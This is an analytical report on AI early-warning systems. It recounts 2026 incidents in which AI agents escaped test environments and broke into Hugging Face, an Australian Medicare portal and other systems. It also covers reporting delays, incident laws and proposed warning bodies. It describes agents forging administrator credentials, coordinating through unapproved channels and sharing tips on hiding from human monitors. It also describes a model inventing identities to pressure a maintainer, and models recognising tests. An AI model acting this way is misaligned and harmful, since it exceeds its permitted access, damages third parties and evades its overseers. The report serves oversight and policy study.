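A clean result from the weakest tests hardly changes the estimate of risk, much as the Ebola test in Ituri revealed little about a species it could not detect. Since the tests' true sensitivity is unknown, the estimate must rest mostly on other evidence, such as what the model can do, which becomes less reassuring as models improve. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

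Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much fuller access for two further publications on 5 November, about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR estimated that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the evidence showed that a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had also been passed.

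If METR is right, Anthropic failed to raise its own alarm when it should have. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also changed the threshold for that alarm. Changing a badly worded threshold may improve it, but it also makes it harder to prove that an alarm came late. Japan's earthquake advisories, by contrast, are based on magnitudes that the agency cannot adjust after an earthquake.

Few outsiders can settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to move faster, which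 would increase the danger. The second reason is a real information hazard, but it coincides exactly with the company's commercial interest, so readers cannot tell how much each reason counted.

### Tests that run out

A test stops giving useful warnings once models get nearly everything right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test could not have distinguished it from a much stronger model. It scored 39% on OpenAI's newer version of the test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which leaves room to measure progress. The security company Irregular keeps a reserve of harder tasks for the same reason. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy tasks in one set and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the "Elite" ones.

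Developers are running out of such reserves in other areas. According to *Section 2*, another summary of Anthropic's testing, the company's best tests of research ability have saturated, and since February 2026 its policy has relied less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is understandable, since a saturated test cannot rule out dangerous capabilities. But an overall assessment relies more on the company's judgement, which METR has already criticised. In May 2026 it objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had relied on staff surveys, which people answer inaccurately.

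Even an unsaturated score may be wrong. The UK institute found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, which can make a model look more capable than it is. It also found that models' apparent capability changes when they are given more computing time, so a tester with a small budget may miss a danger that a well-funded attacker would find. Forecasts have also underestimated progress. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

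### Companies that warn about their own products

Developers have the same reason to warn late as governments that report outbreaks, because they bear all the losses from delaying a release, while most of the harm would fall on others. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one on GPT-6 Astra, resigned in the autumn of 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

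Developers sometimes make large sacrifices. According to Amodei, Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, and probably lost much of a lead of several months. OpenAI gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are better evidence of sincerity than any published policy, because a company can rewrite its policy. Anthropic can change its own at any time, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

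A company can also profit from some warnings. A warning that a model can break into hardened systems advertises its power to customers, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as both its first Critical model and better than Anthropic's best model. The UK institute's result makes it much less plausible that OpenAI exaggerated Astra's abilities, though that suspicion would otherwise be reasonable. A warning that a model deceives its users doesn't attract customers, so a company has less reason to invent one and more reason to withhold it. Outside testers are therefore most needed to check developers' reassurances about how their models behave, but METR had the least confidence in the methods for doing so.

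## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and how long it took to report them

In 2026, some of the tests that developers use to find dangers in AI models caused harm. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Another agent broke into an Australian government server while researching medical spending. The intrusions apparently injured nobody, but they left an unusually well-dated record of how long developers take to notice an incident and tell the people affected.

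### Who noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from the companies, the victims and the researchers who found the incidents. The Google dates come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). A dash means that these sources give no date.

| Target | When it happened | Who noticed | Developer knew | Victim learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
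| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 19–20 July (OpenAI) | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 23–24 July | 27 July, except one not yet reached | 30 July |
| Further organisations | January | Anthropic | August | – | After 31 August |
| Three companies | May | – | – (Google) | – | 18 September |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10–11 September | 24 September |
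| US Department of Education (failed attempt) | 17 June | Transluce | – | 25 September | 25 September |
| Library and Archives Canada (failed attempts) | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | Developer unconfirmed | 28 September | 30 September |

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in earlier that week. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

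The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, monitoring software detected unusual activity on the company's internal network on 19 July, and this alert led OpenAI to discover that its own models were involved. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July. These dates are consistent with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

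### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of behaviour. Responders traced the alert to the right evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. If responders had stopped it then and not restarted it, the run would have ended two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

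A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked the shared service offline. This time responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service down, closed the gaps they knew of and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents had internet access again on 8 July.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight always makes signals look clearer, as with the four unexplained illnesses reported before the Bundibugyo epidemic, which had no proven link to it. The June alert, however, concerned the same evaluation and the same improvised messaging. Escalation failed because the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Health workers make a similar mistake when they see an Ebola patient but do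 not suspect the disease.

At first, outsiders could not tell how long the delay had been. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the signals in May and ends six days before the alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion.

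### Searching old records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

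The review missed a fourth case, from January, because the first search had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the case in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

With so many transcripts, even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms. The four incidents involved seven runs. A detector that caught all seven and wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would raise about 488 alarms, of which 481 (98.6%) would be false. But a small team could read 488 transcripts in a few weeks, so the high share of false alarms is not a good reason to forgo the search.

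More seriously, an agent's reasoning can mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the most troubling case. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

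Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to the Associated Press. Several of the intrusions had happened months before they were announced, and developers found at least some because they knew from the Hugging Face case what to search for. Health workers similarly recheck patients they had diagnosed with malaria after an outbreak alert. The cluster of announcements therefore doesn't show that intrusions became more common in the summer.

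### The email to Medicare

The Australian case shows how long a developer can know about a breach before reporting it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public files. The government says the agent accessed no personal information. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs.

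OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which administers the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency began to assess the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal was vulnerable. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. A contact on call at all hours, like the national focal points that governments keep for the WHO, would have saved several days.

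OpenAI had taken four weeks by then. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the company had not been as fast as it would have liked and said it was trying to balance transparency with a clear understanding.

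That is a reasonable argument for delaying a public announcement but a weak one for delaying a private notice. If, to use invented figures, checking a tip costs an agency $5,000 and criminals finding an open vulnerability would cost it $500,000, a notice is worthwhile if it has at least a 1% chance of preventing that loss. Services Australia needed only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the problem after reading the email. Between 12 August and 15 September, OpenAI had a record of a weakness in a government server that the server's operator had not yet confirmed.

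### What Transluce found from outside

Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, found further attempts without access to any developer's records, because the agents had sent some of their requests through public web services that kept copies. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report attempts between 25 May and 21 June to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They link the last two to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. The agents' activity goes back to at least 6 March, and weaker evidence suggests it goes back to November 2025.

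A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added the two failed attempts listed in the table. Agents had sent a US Department of Education website more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, apparently while looking up school statistics for a benchmark question. The department told reporters it had seen no effect on its services. The researchers do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the methods were similar.

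None of the attempts that Transluce identified seems to have succeeded, but its records cover only requests that passed through the services it searched, and they don't include the agents' instructions or reasoning. Its account of one target also differs from that of Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who said the agent had used the health institute's website only as a member of the public might, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Transluce reports attempted hacking there on 20 and 21 June, a day or two after the Medicare breach, so Marles may have been describing a different visit.

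Other outsiders made similar discoveries. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced more than 15,000 edits on a little-used German programming wiki to AI agents. OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Similar behaviour has been reported in other developers' models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report that Chinese models and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, tried to get round restrictions on a US government website during benchmark runs.

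Much as ProMED does for outbreaks, these researchers publish what they can see of AI incidents without waiting for the responsible party to confirm it, and they say how confident they are. They also depend on luck, since an agent that used a service with no public archive would have left them nothing to find.

### The delays beside 7-1-7

The victim of an intrusion is the nearest equivalent of the health authority in the 7-1-7 target, because the victim can close the security gap and check for damage.

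| Incident | Days from start to detection | Days from detection to telling the victim | Days from start to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-1-7 target | 7 | 1 | – |
| Hugging Face, as the victim | 5 at most | – | 5 |
| Hugging Face, as OpenAI saw it | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Anthropic's earliest case of the first three | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic's January case | 182–242 | – | More than 212 |
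| Google's three companies | – | – | 110–140 |
| Medicare portal | 54 at most | 29 at least | 97 |
| US Department of Education | – | – | 100 |

Ranges are given where the developer disclosed only the month. OpenAI's eight days run from 11 July, when its agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. Detection took 11 days if counted from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access.

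No developer in the table met the detection target, but Hugging Face did, with far less information about the agents than OpenAI had. The developers' delays are harder to excuse than delays in detecting outbreaks, because the developers already had transcripts of what their agents had done. A patient with Ebola, by contrast, may not see a nurse for a week, and the nurse may have no test.

Notification times varied much more, and the difference was largely a matter of choice. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of the alert, when a major company was already investigating and the story was public. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact victims who did not suspect an intrusion. The Medicare notice took at least 29 days.

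The developers at first acted quickly once they recognised a problem. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and reported by the 23rd that it had shut down every workload using that family of models. On 29 July, nine days after linking the agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI found one more copy running.

### What the law required

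California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, and the European Union has rules of its own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of event:

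- death or injury that results when someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- death or injury that results from loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

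Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale from the 2026 intrusions, so the clause on deception is the only one likely to apply. The Hugging Face case is arguable, because OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and passed messages through an unapproved channel, but a lawyer could argue that they deceived software rather than the company. The tips on the German wiki about hiding from human monitors come closer to the clause's wording. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's cases seem to fall outside it, because the agents broke into other people's systems without clearly deceiving their own developer.

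Outsiders cannot check whether anyone filed a report, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state only has to publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. In its July post, Anthropic says it notified its testing partner, the victims and the operators of a software registry. It doesn't mention notifying a government agency, though it may have notified one without saying so.

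New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect in January 2027, too late to apply to any of these incidents. Illinois is the third state with such a law, so a developer may have to report one event to several governments.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face intrusion could well count as such a breach. The Commission does not have to publish the reports.

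The differences matter less than they appear to. If each rule had been in force and had covered the Medicare breach, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Time allowed after discovery | Latest date for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | New York State |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 17 August | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
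| What OpenAI did | At least 29 days | 10 September | Services Australia |

Even the longest of these deadlines would have expired two weeks before OpenAI's email. But they all start when the developer discovers the incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days before that. A developer that never searches its records would have nothing to report. The rules also don't require the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, so Services Australia would have learned sooner only if officials in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels had passed the news on.

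Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The AI Act could complicate these investigations because it exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. The exemption would help OpenAI most with the internal research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never meant to release that model, and less with any model already on sale.

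### Security lapses or warnings of lost control?

Much of the record supports the view that these were ordinary security failures. All four of Anthropic's cases occurred in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, which had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. Meta's and Google's cases also involved tests run by Irregular, and AAP reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar misconfiguration in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* therefore blames the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent failures by models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, was quoted by Common Dreams as objecting to words such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" because, in her view, they confuse autonomy with a faulty reward for a task that people had told the model to do.

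Theo Bearman, a former British official now at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the Hugging Face case "a quintessential warning shot" in the same article. OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown weakness. Nobody had told the agents in the Medicare and Transluce cases to hack anything. They were answering questions about public statistics and turned to hacking when ordinary searches failed. Khlaaf's point about faulty rewards may explain why they did this, but a model that attacks a government server because it was rewarded for finding answers is still dangerous.

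Another case is hard to blame on a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions during the test. According to the Associated Press, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even by telling it that it was dealing with real people.

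Anthropic has moved towards the second view. In July it described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim after a longer investigation. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it rushed its first analysis to disclose the incidents quickly. Early disclosure was still right, since the victims needed to know about the break-ins and could wait for the explanation, but Anthropic could have published the facts without judging the cause.

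OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls its models' actions misaligned with their tasks. It also reports that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary customer use, but less so about internal testing, where developers deliberately remove such safeguards.

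"Loss of control" is too strong if it means that people could not stop the agents. OpenAI shut them down within days of understanding what they were doing, and Anthropic found no sign in its cases that models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. But people can stop an agent only after they notice it. Detection was the slowest part of the process, and in most of these cases the agent had finished long before anyone looked.

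Better-isolated test environments would probably prevent most repeats of the Irregular cases, but they would not help with agents that need internet access for their work. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far those figures apply outside a simulation.

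## Proposed warning bodies for AI and the threshold they would need

New AI incident laws require developers to report to a government office, but none sets up a service to warn others who may be in danger. Since 2024, researchers, former officials and governments have proposed bodies that would issue such warnings. The designs differ in who verifies a report, who hears of it, and whether the response is decided in advance. None seems to specify how likely a disaster must be before the body issues a warning, although a rough calculation suggests that this threshold could reasonably be very low.

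### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In software security, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, often through a coordinating body, and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts this routine to dual-use AI capabilities, which people could use either to cause serious harm or to defend against it. One example is the ability to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

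Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report such capabilities to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. For a biological danger, these might include firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore any attacker, learns of the capability.

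In a hypothetical case, a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure on its own, and tells the coordinator. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads on such threats, verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, then helps federal agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A hostile state builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks achieve little. In practice, the gap could be shorter than a year, because open-weight models have closely followed the best closed ones in cyber ability.

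Finders also have reasons to stay silent. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets or that a report will damage their reputation. Some discoveries are legally risky as well. If a model worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it might be breaking US secrecy law.

The opposite problem is too many reports. Many of the 66 experts interviewed complained, without prompting, that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Under vague definitions, a company that fears punishment for failing to report might report everything, and the coordinator would have to find the few serious cases among hundreds of trivial ones.

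IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a short version of the proposal that the Federation of American Scientists also published, proposes compulsory reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, would coordinate the system. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a similar centre for AI flaws in general. But President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had required developers to report some test results. War on the Rocks noted in 2026 that government and industry had no established way to share information about AI-related biological risks.

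### Responses agreed in advance

A report does little good if the recipient has no plan for responding to it. In a 2024 article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, the policy researcher Akash Wasil asked what the US government would do if its own tests showed that an AI model could help someone develop a new weapon of mass destruction. He expected a rushed reaction and recommended prepared plans and drills like those for pandemics.

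*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to fill this gap by adapting banking rules. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began watching for risks that build up across many banks at once. Mehta proposes doing the same for AI systems that developers use internally, which outsiders rarely see. The first layer of the design keeps the clearinghouse and adds four standing groups of defenders, one each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a written playbook with immediate steps, such as cutting a model off from networks, and criteria for alerting the National Security Council.

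The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as one trick defeating the safeguards of two developers' models around the same time. The intrusions of 2026 suggest that this could be valuable, because several happened during tests involving the same outside partner, Irregular. If Anthropic had reported its cases to a clearinghouse in July, the coordinator could have asked every other client of Irregular to check its records at once.

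The second layer ties safeguards to three measurements. One estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved badly:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

The first measurement multiplies a model's compute by its autonomy and its reach, which are both scored from 0 to 1. A hypothetical model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 40. If its developer isolated it so that reach fell to 0.05, it would score 4. The second measurement is the number of hours of expert testing, with less weight for testers who have limited access or depend on the developer. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can use only the public version count as 200. The third measurement is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A high score on the first measurement or a low score on either of the others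 would trigger stronger safeguards, such as more isolation, slower deployment or an independent audit.

Mehta's first measurement has two weaknesses. It would have given a low score to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because their developer believed it had isolated them. Mehta sets a minimum value for reach, but only a fairly high minimum would have helped there. The measurement also scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry, so the scores would not change if every developer doubled its agents' autonomy at once. The coordinator would have to notice the build-up from other evidence, such as results on standard tests.

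Mehta admits that his measurements are estimates based on other estimates and could give false assurance. He proposes a voluntary pilot because neither of the US agencies he has in mind has the power to require reports.

### A weekly council in Washington

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, thinks the missing step is putting together the separate warning signs about AI. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's incidents, she recalls the scattered reports that reached US agencies in the summer before the attacks of 11 September 2001. She wants the federal government to bring technical leaders from AI companies together with senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents is and what to do if it is true.

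Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. It would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more government tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this needs no new law or agency. While at CISA she ran a similar forum for cyber threats, and competitors cooperated when the government convened them.

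Naming one responsible official is the best part of the plan, since early alerts can fail to reach anyone able to both understand and act on them, as happened at OpenAI. The plan's weakness is that a group that meets weekly to imagine worst cases will always find one. Easterly supports her case with disasters that followed ignored warnings, including the *Challenger* explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, but nobody has counted the similar warnings that were not followed by disaster. The council would need to assign a probability to each scenario, or the official would have no basis for treating one week's assessment differently from the next.

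### The Paris Call and an international alarm

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also includes four civil society groups. The signatories promise "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and losses of control, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

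ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes more specific promises. Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of model tests in a standard format, and governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. But the French announcement sets no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

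The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Their absence matters more than the declaration's wording. Models from both Google and Meta hacked other companies during tests in 2026, so the promised alerts would not cover two of the four developers that have confirmed such intrusions.

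In September, 20 countries had suggested a stronger institution in a joint statement at the UN, which called on governments to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Without American cooperation, such an institution would depend on what US companies chose to tell it, much as the WHO depends on governments for news of outbreaks.

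### Independent forecasters

Sentinel, a small organisation of forecasters, already issues warnings without waiting for a treaty or a law. Its software collects millions of news items a week, language models pick out those that might precede a large-scale catastrophe, and forecasters estimate probabilities for a weekly newsletter. Sur and Sempere (2025) say in *Sentinel* that the organisation monitors social media for AI incidents and new pathogens, and also follows Chinese military news.

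The original plan also included an emergency team, which the forecasters would alert when they judged a risk high enough. According to the *Sentinel funding memo*, its ten members would do whatever seemed most useful, from contacting influential people to gathering data on the ground. Sentinel now calls this team "somewhat inactive". Money is one constraint, since in 2025 it had secured only $700,000 of a planned $1.6 million budget.

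Sentinel resembles ProMED, the outbreak-reporting service. It can publish what officials would rather keep quiet, but it has access only to public information. Its forecasters could have discussed the Hugging Face intrusion on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced it, but not the alerts inside OpenAI three weeks earlier.

| Design | Who reports | Who verifies | Who receives the warning | What follows |
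|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | Developers, testers, researchers | The lead agency for the threat | Agencies and companies, in private | Countermeasures before publication |
| Mehta | The same groups, about internal systems | A government coordinator and evaluators | Four standing groups of defenders | Playbooks and automatic safeguards |
| Easterly's council | AI companies and intelligence agencies | The council | One White House official | Whatever the official orders |
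| Paris Call | Companies and governments that signed | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Sentinel | Nobody; it searches public sources | Its forecasters | Newsletter readers | A reserve team, now mostly inactive |

### Annual reports and the evidence dilemma

Two scientific groups assess AI for governments at regular intervals instead of sounding alarms. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, summarises research on the most advanced systems, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The countries listed include China but not the United States. The writers control the content and make no policy recommendations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. It covers AI's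 benefits and social effects as well as its dangers, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities.

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel describes the same difficulty and adds that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

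Annual reports can explain this dilemma but do little to resolve it. The UN panel published its report ten days before OpenAI's agents began taking confidential data from Hugging Face, and its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold between annual reports. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which might help.

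The assessments are still useful to a warning body because they establish what scientists from rival countries accept. Governments that have already agreed on what counts as a dangerous capability will have less to argue about when someone reports one.

The dilemma is also less severe when early action imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. A government can order two weeks of extra testing on weak evidence and lose little if the evidence turns out to be wrong, whereas a law that stays in force until Congress repeals it can outlast its usefulness by decades.

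### A threshold for a rare catastrophe

Suppose that responding to an AI warning costs $2 billion, perhaps for halting some models, fixing critical software and putting emergency teams on standby. The feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the response would avert a tenth of that, or $100 billion. By the cost–loss rule, a warning is worth issuing when the probability of catastrophe is above 2% ($2 billion divided by $100 billion). On average, 49 of every 50 warnings issued at exactly that probability would be followed by no catastrophe.

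A better response lowers the threshold. If officials had no plan and averted only 1% of the loss, or $10 billion, the threshold for acting would be a probability of 20%. Playbooks and drills therefore make a body's warnings more effective and allow it to warn on weaker evidence.

False alarms may also reduce compliance. This costs nothing for warnings issued at exactly 2%, because their average benefit only equals their cost. The damage comes when people ignore a later, better-founded warning. Suppose the body will one day issue a warning at a probability of 20%. With full compliance, that warning is worth 20% of $100 billion minus the $2 billion cost, or $18 billion. If one false alarm now cuts compliance by 5%, it costs 5% of $18 billion, or $0.9 billion. Adding this cost of lost trust, *T*, to the rule gives

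(*C* + *T*)/(*L* + *T*) = (2 + 0.9)/(100 + 0.9) = 2.9%.

| Fall in compliance after a false alarm | Cost of lost trust | Warning threshold | Share of false alarms at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2.0% | 98% |
| 5% | $0.9 billion | 2.9% | 97% |
| 20% | $3.6 billion | 5.4% | 95% |
| 50% | $9 billion | 10.1% | 90% |

Even if a single false alarm halved compliance, the body should still issue warnings that have a 90% chance of being false. Repeated false alarms are more dangerous. If each one cuts compliance by 5% and trust never recovers, 60% of people will respond after ten false alarms and only 8% after 49. Compliance would fall that far within a year if a council called for the full response every week.

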